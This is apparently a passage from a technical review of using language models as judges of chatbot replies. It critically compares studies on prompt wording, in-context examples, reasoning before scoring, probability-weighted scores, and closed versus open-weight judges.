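| First three | 0.555 | 0.538 | 0.144 |
| Random three | 0.549 | 0.562 | 0.281 |
| First six | 0.629 | 0.466 | 0.358 |
| Random six | 0.659 | 0.516 | 0.659 |

Without examples, the judge's scores followed people's ratings fairly well for the scriptwriter's replies but not at all for the model's. A developer who saw only the overall correlation of 0.519 would not have known that the judge was useless for rating chatbot replies. Adding six random examples raised the correlation for the model's replies to 0.659 but lowered it for the scriptwriter's.

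These figures are uncertain because they come from only 46 replies. The 95% interval around 0.519 runs from about 0.27 to 0.70, which includes the best result with examples. The change for model-written replies is large enough to be more convincing, but with only 23 replies, a true correlation of zero could produce a measured one anywhere from −0.41 to 0.41.

The examples also came from the conversation the judge was rating. Lu and colleagues don't report whether they left the example replies out of the test. If they kept them in, the judge had already seen the correct scores for some of the replies it was tested on. Even if they left them out, examples from one negotiation may not help with another, and the researchers had no human ratings for the three other scenarios where they used the judge.

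Examples didn't help with every quality. Six random examples raised the correlation from 0.157 to 0.406 for naturalness and from 0.298 to 0.482 for interest, but lowered it from 0.478 to 0.211 for how well a reply used the background information. A developer who needs several scores may therefore want to use examples for only some of them.

Rated examples also helped ChatGPT in the DSTC11 team's later experiment, but they hardly helped Llama 2. Retrieving similar examples for each turn brought no further improvement. In the role-play study, random examples beat the opening turns by only 0.03 with six examples and did no better with three. So neither study gives a strong reason to choose examples by an elaborate method.

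One sensible method is to choose examples that cover the range of human scores. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of stories, groups rated stories by score and takes representative examples from the groups. The examples come from a fifth of its 97 stories, and the judge is tested only on the rest, so the prompt doesn't reveal the human scores for the test stories.

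### Giving the judge a role

Many prompts begin by telling the model that it is an expert evaluator. There is little evidence that this brings scores closer to people's, though it might encourage the model to apply stricter standards. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found no consistent benefit from including the role in its reworded prompts.

Some roles change the question the model is answering. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asks models whether a reply would change the view of someone who posted an opinion online. The model either plays that person and reports whether its "own" view has changed, or acts as an outside observer and predicts the person's reaction. A chatbot judge could likewise play the user or predict what the user would think. Raters in most dialogue datasets read other people's conversations, so the observer's role is closer to theirs.

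### Asking about a speaker instead of a statement

Showing a judge a chatbot's factual reply as part of a conversation, as human raters see it, can make the judge more willing to agree. In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2026) took 790 questions about common misconceptions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They presented each answer first as a statement and then as the words of a speaker in a two-line conversation. The judge had to say whether the statement was correct in the first case and whether the speaker was correct in the second.

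The reported average change in performance, 9.24%, is the average size of the change in accuracy, in percentage points, across five judges and both types of answer, counting rises and falls alike. For example, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on correct answers rose from 60.2% to 75.1% when they came from a speaker, while its accuracy on incorrect answers fell from 80.3% to 67.3%. These changes nearly cancel out. The published accuracies also show how often each judge rated an answer correct, assuming it always gave a clear verdict.

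| Judge | Accuracy, statements | Accuracy, speakers | Said "correct", statements | Said "correct", speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70.2% | 71.2% | 40% | 54% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 73.5% | 77.0% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.8% | 74.7% | 49% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.4% | 57.4% | 28% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4% | 55.6% | 24% | 20% |

The conversation made three of the judges much more lenient but hardly affected their overall accuracy. Rabbani and colleagues describe this leniency as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with people at the expense of the truth. However, half of the answers were correct, so GPT-4o mini and Mistral had been rejecting too many. The conversation brought them closer to the right balance, and only Gemma became clearly too lenient.

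Part of the effect may come from the wording. The statements took the form "The correct answer to [the question] is [the answer]", which is a stronger claim than giving the answer in conversation. If an answer was true but incomplete, a judge could reasonably reject the statement and accept the conversational reply. The study also measured accuracy on facts, so it doesn't show which version would agree better with people's ratings of replies. The later *DialDefer*, by Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, also found that models judged identical claims differently depending on whether a speaker made them.

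### What holds across datasets

Naming the quality is the safest of these changes. In Murugadoss and colleagues' tests, it raised the average correlation on all eight datasets, though only by 0.005 on Topical-Chat. Adding the full rubric then raised the correlation on four datasets, left Topical-Chat unchanged and lowered it slightly on the other three. The largest gains were on stories with unusual criteria and on step-by-step reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* also reports that detailed rubrics help with reasoning tasks but hurt with code when they include irrelevant criteria.

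The effect of a prompt also depends on the judge. The study of journal articles ran the same 58 prompts on several models, and the prompts that worked best for Gemma 3 tended to work worst for ChatGPT 4.1-mini (the correlation between the two models' results was −0.68). For example, telling the judge that it would see only the title and abstract was associated with poor results for Gemma and good ones for ChatGPT. Bavaresco and colleagues found no prompting strategy that helped consistently across their datasets and models.

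Better instructions also don't reliably make a strong model agree closely with people. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the judges tested on conversational replies. Even after extensive work on the prompt, its correlation with human ratings was only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style.

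## Should the judge give only a score, or explain and reason first?

Asking a judge to explain its score can bring its scores closer to human ratings, but the best-known evidence for this on dialogue is weaker than it looks, and in some tests explaining made the judge worse. Results differ partly because researchers convert the judge's answer into a number in different ways. If the scoring program can read the probability of each possible score, a score without reasoning can be more useful than one with it.

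### The main answer forms

The examples below are invented answers about the mushroom risotto reply.

| Form | What the judge writes |
|---|---|
| Score only | "4" |
| Free answer | Whatever it likes, such as "4" or "I'd give this a 4" |
| Score, then explanation | "Rating: 4. The dish suits a vegetarian, but the reply is brief." |
| Analysis, then score | "The dish suits a vegetarian, but the reply is brief. Rating: 4" |
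| Generated evaluation steps | "4", after following a list of steps that a model wrote beforehand |
| Built-in reasoning | Any of these, after reasoning that the model does by default |

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced evaluation steps written by the model itself. Liu and colleagues gave the model the task and the definition of a quality, added the line "Evaluation Steps:" and let it continue. They then put the resulting list in the prompt for every reply. Although they call this a chain of thought, the model writes the steps before it sees any reply, so it isn't reasoning about a particular one. Their steps for engagingness end with a request for a brief explanation, but the last lines of the same prompt contain an instruction to give "scores ONLY".

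The steps seem to add little. On news summaries, they raised GPT-4's average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.500 to 0.514. When Chiang and Lee tried generated steps with ChatGPT on Topical-Chat, the correlations for naturalness, coherence and engagingness changed by no more than 0.025, and the correlation for groundedness fell from 0.358 to 0.311. They note that the steps often paraphrase the criteria already in the prompt.

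### The test on Topical-Chat

Chiang and Lee also compared the first four forms in the table, using ChatGPT as the judge. They kept the task description and criteria the same and changed only the closing lines of the prompt. These are the Pearson correlations between ChatGPT's scores and human ratings over all 360 replies.

| Answer form | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Mean |
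|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.408 | 0.443 | 0.557 | 0.358 | 0.44 |
| Free answer | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.611 | 0.563 | 0.54 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.567 | 0.580 | 0.54 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.573 | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.725 | 0.60 |

Analysing first appears to double the correlation for groundedness and to help with everything else, and Chiang and Lee advise always asking ChatGPT to explain or analyse. But the last row is doubtful. The 360 replies are six candidates for each of 60 conversations, and an appendix gives correlations calculated separately for each conversation's six replies and then averaged.

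| Answer form | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.431 | 0.507 | 0.631 | 0.666 | 0.56 |
| Free answer | 0.572 | 0.523 | 0.676 | 0.747 | 0.63 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.610 | 0.771 | 0.62 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.573 | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.725 | 0.60 |

The analysis-first row is identical in both tables to three decimal places on all four qualities, although every other row differs. One of the two is almost certainly a copying error, probably the one in the first table, because its groundedness figure of 0.725 is close to the others in the second table and far above those in the first.

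If so, 0.725 should be compared with 0.666, not 0.358. On that basis, analysing first helped clearly with naturalness and slightly with groundedness, made no difference to engagingness, and did slightly worse on coherence. The average gain shrinks from 0.16 to 0.04, and the free answer performs best.

The same study has stronger evidence from news summaries, where analysing first raised the average correlation from 0.35 to 0.52. But with the published G-Eval prompt for fluency, analysing first significantly lowered agreement with the human raters. That prompt used a scale of 1 to 3, while the raters had scored from 1 to 5 using different criteria. This probably happened because ChatGPT stuck more closely to the criteria it had just discussed. Matching the rubric to the human raters' instructions may therefore matter more when the judge analyses first than when it only gives a number.

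### Why would permission to write freely help?

Even when allowed to answer freely, ChatGPT usually returned a single number, as it did when the prompt allowed nothing else. Oddly, the numbers from the free-answer prompt agreed better with people. Chiang and Lee conclude that what the model is allowed to write matters more than what it actually writes.

A simpler possible explanation is that the free-answer prompt repeats the definition and the scale after the conversation, just before the judge answers. It ends with a full question, which for groundedness is whether the reply uses the given fact, with 0 meaning no and 1 meaning yes. The score-only prompt ends with a form containing the name of the quality, such as "Groundedness:". Groundedness, the least familiar of the four terms, gained the most in the first table, which fits this explanation. A prompt with the full question and an instruction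 to return only a number would show whether the question or the free answer made the difference, but Chiang and Lee didn't test one.

Asking a judge to explain its score after giving it improves the score, even though a language model writes from left to right and the explanation comes too late to affect it. The request for an explanation is in the prompt, however, so it can affect the score. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to justify its rating gives one that is easy to justify, and that ratings close to people's are easier to justify.

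If the need to justify the rating were the main reason, asking for an explanation should work better than allowing a free answer. On Topical-Chat, the two averages are the same in the first table (0.54) and nearly the same in the second (0.62 against 0.63). On summaries, asking for an explanation did better by 0.06 on average, but nearly all of that gain came from two of the four qualities. The prompts also differ in format, since one makes the answer start with "Rating:". A fairer test would keep that format and ask for something irrelevant after the score, such as the number of words in the reply. If agreement rose just as much, the need to justify the rating couldn't be the cause.

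Whatever the reason, a developer who finds that this form works doesn't have to pay for the explanations, because the program can stop the model as soon as it has written the score, and the score will be the same.

### A newer test that seems to disagree

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, found that asking for an explanation sharply lowered agreement with human ratings for yes-or-no judges but changed it little for judges using a five-point scale. Their dataset, UPHELD, contains conversations written by professional scriptwriters. At each point in a conversation, several models wrote a version of the next turn, and five people rated how closely each version matched the scriptwriter's in content and style. The table gives the judges' correlations with these ratings and with ratings collected the same way for a smaller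 set of Topical-Chat conversations.

| Judge's answer | Content, UPHELD | Style, UPHELD | Content, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Yes or no, with explanation | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 1 to 5, with explanation | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The large drop for yes-or-no answers is almost no evidence about the effect of explanations, because the judge's task also changes between the two prompts. It decides whether two turns contain the same information when no explanation is requested, but whether a turn "seems natural and human generated" when one is. A judge that does the second task well will agree less with ratings of shared content.

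The two five-point prompts are more alike, though the one that asks for an explanation leaves out the descriptions of scores 1 and 5. Asking for an explanation had a small effect with these prompts. It lowered the judge's agreement with people from 0.63 to 0.56 on turns where all five people gave the same rating, and raised it by 0.01 or 0.02 on turns where people agreed less.

A reply can also be good without matching the scriptwriter's turn. The risotto suggestion would score badly for content if the scriptwriter had suggested lasagne. UPHELD does include ratings of whether each turn was a reasonable continuation, which is closer to appropriateness, but no judge prompt produced scores that correlated above 0.13 with them. Almost every turn was reasonable, so there was little variation to detect. UPHELD therefore mostly measures something different from what Chiang and Lee measured, rather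 than contradicting their result.

### Reading a score from the judge's probabilities

Suppose a judge that gives only a score assigns these probabilities to the possible scores for the risotto reply.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The most likely score is 4, and a program that reads only the judge's text will usually record that. The expected score is the average weighted by these probabilities:

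2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.10 = 3.6.

The expected score is lower than 4 because the judge assigns a much higher probability to a 3 than to a 5. For the omelette reply, the judge might assign probabilities of 0.1 to a 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5. The most likely score is again 4, but the expected score is 4.2. The two replies would tie if we used only the score in the judge's text, but the omelette reply ranks first if we use the probabilities.

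For yes-or-no questions, Zhang and colleagues used P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), which is also an expected score, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0.

Liu and colleagues used expected scores because the judge's written scores were too coarse. One digit, such as 3, often dominated, and the model usually gave whole numbers even when asked for decimals. On summaries, expected scores raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4, but they lowered GPT-4's Kendall correlation from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to ties, which count neither for nor against the judge in Kendall's formula. Coarse scores can therefore produce a higher Kendall correlation, because a judge that gives two summaries the same score can't put them in the wrong order.

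OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by drawing 20 answers for each text. In the risotto example, single answers have a standard deviation of 0.8, so the average of 20 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.35 around 3.6. That is enough to reverse the order of some replies with similar scores. Reading the probabilities directly takes a single call and gives 3.6 every time, as long as the probabilities don't change between runs.

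Drawing several answers also helps only if the answers differ. At a low temperature, the judge nearly always gives its most likely score, so the average is hardly finer than one answer. When Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.3 on summaries, the average correlation fell by 0.09 for the score-only prompt with generated steps, by 0.08 when the judge analysed first, and by only 0.01 when it gave a score and then an explanation.

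With a score-only prompt, reading the probabilities also avoids parsing. If the judge writes an analysis first, the program still has to find the score at the end. The method only works if the model represents each number as a single token, which Qwen does not, and if the model's owner makes the probabilities available.

### When reasoning removes useful doubt

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether judges should reason before giving a score that a program computes from the judge's output probabilities. They used pairs of chatbot answers in which people preferred one. The judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 and was counted right if the preferred answer scored higher, or half right if the two tied. These are the results on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

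| Judge | Most likely score, with reasoning | Most likely score, no reasoning | Expected score, with reasoning | Expected score, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Expected scores did better than the most likely scores for every judge, with or without reasoning. Across all the study's settings, including direct comparisons, they did better in 92 of 120 cases. Leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points with expected scores, but by only 1.4 points with the most likely scores.

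Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because reasoning narrows the range of scores the judge is likely to give. Once the judge has written that a reply is helpful but brief, nearly all the probability goes to a single score, even if the judge could just as easily have written something else. On the nine-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. With reasoning, the expected score is almost the same as the most likely score, so it no longer reflects slight preferences between similar answers.

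Those slight preferences matter because ties are common. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs and Llama's on 35%. On the tied pairs, the answer with the higher expected score was still the one people preferred about 70% of the time. Even with the scale widened to 99 points, the most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama.

This may also explain why reasoning did better in Chiang and Lee's experiments. They averaged 20 answers, each with its own analysis, so differences between the analyses could still affect the final score. Wang and colleagues generated only the most likely analysis for each answer and acknowledge that they didn't try combining several. They also used only one reasoning prompt in each setting.

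Reasoning still helped the smaller judges when they had to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring them. Without it, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. So the case against reasoning applies mainly to rating, which most dialogue tests ask for. The benefit may differ, however, when the target is people's ratings of conversational replies.

### What TrustJudge adds

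*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes two changes to the expected score. The judge rates on a 100-point scale, which the program converts back to five points, and the program rescales the probabilities of the permitted scores to add up to 1. The second change matters when the judge might start its answer with something other than a number. If it gave "The" a probability of 0.2 and kept the same proportions between the scores, the unadjusted sum for the risotto reply would drop from 3.6 to 0.8 × 3.6 = 2.88, even though the reply was no worse. Dividing by 0.8 restores the 3.6.

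The formula is worth checking before copying the method. As printed, it exponentiates the probabilities themselves, which treats all five scores as almost equally likely and gives the risotto reply a 3.12. The text describes converting the probabilities to logits first. If those logits are the logarithms of the probabilities, the result is the ordinary expected score. The experiments also kept only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so at most 20 of the 100 scores could count towards a token's average.

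*TrustJudge* aims to make a judge's scores consistent with its own direct comparisons. The two conflict if, for example, the judge scores one answer higher but picks the other when comparing them side by side.

| Judge | Conflicts, written score | Conflicts, expected score | Conflicts, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
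| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from using expected scores, as Liu and colleagues had already done. TrustJudge's changes lower the conflict rate by only another 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. Some of the improvement is automatic, because two equal scores count as a conflict whenever the judge prefers one of the answers, and finer scores are rarely equal.

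Fewer conflicts don't necessarily mean better agreement with people. *TrustJudge* also reports how often its method's score was closer than the written score to a reference score that people had verified. On the five-point scale, it was closer 45% to 57% of the time, depending on the judge, and 51% on average. That is hardly better than chance, so the paper is better evidence for consistency than for accuracy.

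### Models that reason by default

Many current models reason before every answer. Asking for only a score shortens the visible answer but doesn't stop the reasoning. A study that compares answer forms on these models therefore has to report the reasoning setting, because its "score only" condition may include more reasoning than ChatGPT's longest analysis did in 2023.

Results on whether reasoning helps are mixed. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of LLM judges, reports that longer reasoning has significantly improved their accuracy and fairness. In *TrustJudge*, however, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had conflicts between its scores and comparisons in 58.8% of cases, against 29.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model of the same size. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge. Using expected scores lowered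 its rate to 53.6%, and TrustJudge's changes lowered it further to 49.3%. This is poor evidence about how well larger reasoning models agree with people, because the test covered a single small model and measured consistency.

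## How closely do closed and open-weight models agree with people?

In 2023, the best closed judges agreed with people clearly better than any open-weight judge in the same tests. By 2025, the best closed and open-weight judges were almost level in a comparison that gave every judge the same prompt, but the top judge's correlation with people's judgments was only 0.475.

Openness itself probably explains little of the early gap between closed and open-weight models. Whether outsiders can download a model doesn't directly affect how well it rates a reply, and the open-weight models in the first comparisons were far smaller than the closed ones.

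### Thirty judges in 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested 28 open-weight models, with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and two closed ones, ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2 Bison. They used six datasets of replies and six of whole conversations, and assessed five qualities at each level. They also ran GPT-4, but only on the data that people had rated. The table gives Pearson correlations, averaged over the five qualities, for the closed models and the two best open-weight ones.

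| Judge | Replies, all ratings | Replies, human ratings only | Conversations, all ratings | Conversations, human ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | – | 0.564 | – | 0.669 |
| ChatGPT (closed) | 0.554 | 0.479 | 0.644 | 0.627 |
| PaLM 2 Bison (closed) | 0.541 | 0.452 | 0.605 | 0.597 |
| Tulu 13B (open) | 0.444 | 0.361 | 0.564 | 0.595 |
| Chimera 13B (open) | 0.428 | 0.354 | 0.567 | 0.573 |

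On replies, ChatGPT scored 0.554 and Tulu 0.444. But the "all ratings" columns partly measure agreement with GPT-4, because the datasets lacked human ratings for some qualities and Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 supply the many missing ratings. For conversations, only FED had human ratings of the five qualities, and GPT-4 supplied every rating for the other five datasets.

With human ratings alone, ChatGPT's lead over Tulu was 12 points for replies but only 3 for conversations. FED has about 125 conversations, far too few to distinguish the two models' conversation scores of 0.627 and 0.595. For replies, the lead was 3 points on relevance and 5 on overall quality, but around 20 on specificity and interestingness.

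Zhang and colleagues also scored the two groups of models differently. The closed models, ChatGPT and PaLM 2, wrote scores for all five qualities at once, and the researchers averaged five runs. The open-weight models answered a separate question about each quality. They sometimes failed to write a usable score, so the researchers used the probability of "Yes" instead.

It isn't clear which group this favoured. Scores taken from probabilities usually did better than written ones in the later tests by Wang and colleagues, which suggests the method helped the open-weight judges. But "Is the response relevant to the context?" is a yes-or-no question, so a judge could be almost certain of "Yes" for both a good reply and an excellent one. Scoring Tulu both ways would have shown how much the method mattered.

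Agreement with people varied more among open-weight models than between Tulu and ChatGPT. On replies, Tulu 13B scored 0.148 higher than Vicuna 13B, which is built on the same base model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to Tulu's more varied training instructions. Dolly 12B, which is only slightly smaller, scored 0.020. For conversations, averaging the three best open-weight judges for each quality gave 0.643, level with ChatGPT, but the same method reached only 0.496 for replies.

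ChatGPT lost its lead in another test. Zhang and colleagues damaged good replies and conversations, then counted how often each judge lowered its score by more than a set amount. When they swapped the reply for a random one, PaLM 2 lowered its score that much in 62% of cases, Tulu in 42% and ChatGPT in 39%. When the new reply contradicted the conversation, PaLM 2 did so in 53% of cases, Tulu in 52% and ChatGPT in 10%. For damaged conversations, the open-weight Llama 2 13B Chat had the highest average, 39%, compared with 22% for ChatGPT. A judge that uses a narrow range of scores can fail this test even if it always lowers its score a little, so the scoring method probably affects these results too.

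### Llama 3 and GPT-4o in 2024

*On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* compared closed and open-weight judges using the same prompt and the scores each model wrote in its reply. Three experts rated 100 short conversations written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4, a closed model, had a Spearman correlation of 0.378 with their overall ratings, compared with 0.212 for Llama 3 70B and 0.195 for Llama 3 8B, which are both open-weight. GPT-3.5, also closed, did no better than the Llama models, at 0.186. With 100 conversations, each figure has a margin of error of almost 0.2.

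The prompt may have reduced the weaker judges' agreement with people. When GPT-3.5 used the G-Eval method, which averages 20 answers, its correlation rose from 0.186 to 0.272, nearly halving its gap with GPT-4. GPT-4's correlation hardly changed, at 0.379. The study tested Llama 3 only with the prompt that worked worst for GPT-3.5, so a different prompt might have narrowed Llama 3's gap as well.

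These correlations are lower than most from 2023, probably because the conversations contained fewer obvious mistakes than those in the older datasets. The experts found no fluency problems in any of the 100 conversations.

In a 2024 comparison, revised in 2025, Bavaresco and colleagues also gave closed and open-weight models the same prompts. These reused the human raters' instructions where available and included an added instruction to give only a permitted answer. The table gives Spearman correlations for two sets of chatbot replies, each averaged over four qualities, and for all 15 datasets with graded ratings, most of which don't involve chatbots.

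| Judge | Persona-Chat | Topical-Chat | All 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 (closed) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (open) | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (open) | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| One human rater | 0.61 | 0.56 | – |

The last row is an estimate of the human ceiling, the correlation between one person's ratings and the combined ratings of everyone who rated the same replies. The combined ratings include that person's own, so the estimate is somewhat too high. Even so, GPT-4o's correlation was less than half the ceiling on both datasets.

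Llama 3.1 agreed with people much less than GPT-4o did on Persona-Chat and slightly more on Topical-Chat. These results are weak evidence about which model judges dialogue better, because most of the correlations on these two datasets were not significantly different from zero. Over all 15 datasets, both open-weight models in the table were level with Gemini 1.5.

The random scores that replaced invalid answers explain almost none of this, because the judges in the table gave valid answers at least 98% of the time.

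The low figure for Topical-Chat is surprising because Chiang and Lee obtained an average correlation of 0.44 on the same replies in 2023, with the older ChatGPT and a prompt that allowed only a score. They averaged 20 answers per reply, calculated Pearson's correlation instead of Spearman's, and scored partly different qualities. These choices can evidently matter more than replacing ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Better prompt wording is a less likely explanation for their higher figure, since Bavaresco and colleagues found no systematic gain from rewording their prompts, adding examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning.

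### Twelve judges with one prompt

*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) provides the most useful comparison of closed and open-weight judges on chatbot conversations. The researchers had two language models play users and talk to eight open-weight chatbots in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. Each simulated user had a situation, a personality and a mood. The researchers then chose 100 conversations in each language from a total of about 36,000.

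People with professional training in linguistics then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 and marked whether the chatbot had shown any of eight problems, such as repetition or a lack of empathy. In one French conversation, a user had spilled coffee on a keyboard, and the chatbot suggested removing it with a spatula or a bread knife. The annotator marked a lack of common sense and gave the conversation a 3.

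All twelve judges received the annotators' guidelines as their prompt. The table gives Spearman's correlation between their overall ratings and the human ones across all 600 conversations.

| Judge | Access | Reasons before answering | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Closed | Yes | 0.475 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Open | Yes | 0.464 |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | Closed | No | 0.458 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | No | 0.453 |
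| GPT-5, medium reasoning | Closed | Yes | 0.452 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | Open | No | 0.421 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | Yes | 0.420 |
| Kimi-K2 | Open | No | 0.411 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Yes | 0.404 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Open | Yes | 0.397 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | No | 0.356 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | No | 0.282 |

The correlation with human judgments was only 0.011 higher for OpenAI's o3 than for Kimi-K2-Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. With 600 conversations, a correlation of this size has a margin of error of about 0.06, so either model could be the better judge. The six closed judges averaged 0.435 and the six open-weight ones 0.396. The range within each group was much larger than that difference, and the open-weight average would be 0.419 without DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since replaced most of these judges, so the ranking applies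 to 2025.

Mendonça and colleagues conclude that reasoning models judge better than non-reasoning ones, except among OpenAI's models. Their figures for overall ratings support this less firmly. Three pairs in the table differ in little besides reasoning. Reasoning raised Kimi-K2's correlation by 0.053, but lowered Qwen3-Next's by 0.024 and GPT-5's by 0.006. The larger gains for DeepSeek and Gemini come from comparing different models, so other differences in training could explain them.

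Reasoning seems to have helped more with finding specific problems, mainly because the reasoning judges missed fewer of them. Mendonça and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that really have the problem, with recall, the share of real problems that the judge flags. Suppose people find that 20 conversations lack empathy. A judge flags 10 conversations, and 6 of them are among the 20. Its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.3, so its F1 score is

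2 × 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.4.

Every judge scored below 0.4 on both missing empathy and lack of common sense. The judges came much closer to people on false statements, repetition and unintelligible replies. They also recognised conversations without a given problem about as well as people did, but this is easier because most conversations don't have that problem.

This is also why accuracy is a poor measure here. If 20 of 600 conversations lack empathy, a judge that never flags the problem is right 97% of the time but misses all 20. The judges' accuracy was often above 85%, even for problems they usually missed.

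Disagreement between the human annotators limits how high the correlations can go. In the four languages with two annotators, Krippendorff's alpha for the overall rating, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, ranged from 0.26 in Chinese to 0.47 in English. German and Spanish had only one annotator each, so the human scores there depend on one person's taste. Comparisons between languages are therefore uncertain. Still, DeepSeek-V3 did noticeably worse in French and Spanish, while OpenAI's models were fairly stable across all six languages.

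GPT-4.1 also labelled the full collection, and Mendonça and colleagues used those labels to choose a balanced sample of problems and scores for the test. Problems that GPT-4.1 can't detect were less likely to be selected, so the test may make judges in general look better than they are. The effect on GPT-4.1's own result is less clear, because the sample also contains conversations that it flagged wrongly.

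The simulated users may have made the task harder. A real person who gets a nonsensical answer might reply "What?", giving the judge a sign that something went wrong. Language models playing users tend to be cooperative and rarely complain.

The next table compares the best judge of each kind in the four studies.

| Comparison | Best closed judge | Best open-weight judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
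| Zhang and colleagues, 2023: replies, human ratings only | GPT-4, 0.564 | Tulu 13B, 0.361 | 0.20 |
| *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, 2024: conversations | GPT-4, 0.378 | Llama 3 70B, 0.212 | 0.17 |
| Bavaresco and colleagues, 2024: average of two reply datasets | GPT-4o, 0.24 | Mixtral 8x22B, 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Mendonça and colleagues, 2025: conversations | o3, 0.475 | Kimi-K2-Thinking, 0.464 | 0.01 |

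Correlations in different rows aren't comparable, because the data, the formulas and the level of rating changed. The gaps between closed and open-weight models are a rougher but fairer guide, and they shrank each time. But the size of the best open-weight judge also rose from 13 billion parameters to about a trillion, so the narrowing gap is no reason to expect a small open-weight model to match a leading closed one.

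### The same generation of judges can do very well or very badly

Tests of newer closed judges have given very different results. In *Style over Substance*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues tested judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash on social conversations between several people. The judges had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.11 to 0.17 with human judgements. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, that means they matched people in 55% to 59% of cases.

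The judges could detect extreme changes of topic, but they preferred remarks that sounded like an AI assistant. In a group chat about the sister's visit, a friend might write "ooh risotto, I'm in", but a judge with this preference would favour "Risotto is a wonderful choice! Would you like some tips?" Samanta and colleagues conclude that the judges were classifying style instead of following the conversation. If a developer wants a chatbot to sound like a friend, choosing replies by such a judge's scores would make it sound more like an assistant.

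Claude Opus 5 did much better on a narrower question. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) had pairs of voice models that could listen and speak at the same time talk to each other for a minute in assigned roles, such as doctor and patient. Five human experts judged whether the speaker stayed in its role in 140 performances from 100 conversations. Opus 5 agreed with the experts' majority verdict on 89.3% of the performances and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 on 85.0%, a difference of six performances.

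Pairs of experts agreed 77% to 88% of the time, and Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because a majority vote removes some individual quirks and so is easier to match than one person's opinion. Comparing each expert with the majority of the other four would be fairer.

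Even so, 89.3% is far above chance. Opus 5 counted about 59% of all performances in the full study as in role. If the experts used that label equally often, chance agreement would be about 52% and kappa about 0.78, compared with at most 0.17 in the group conversations. Much of the difference may come from the question being judged. A transcript shows when a doctor leaves the role to chat about football, but whether a remark suits a group of friends depends on who they are and what they have been saying to each other.

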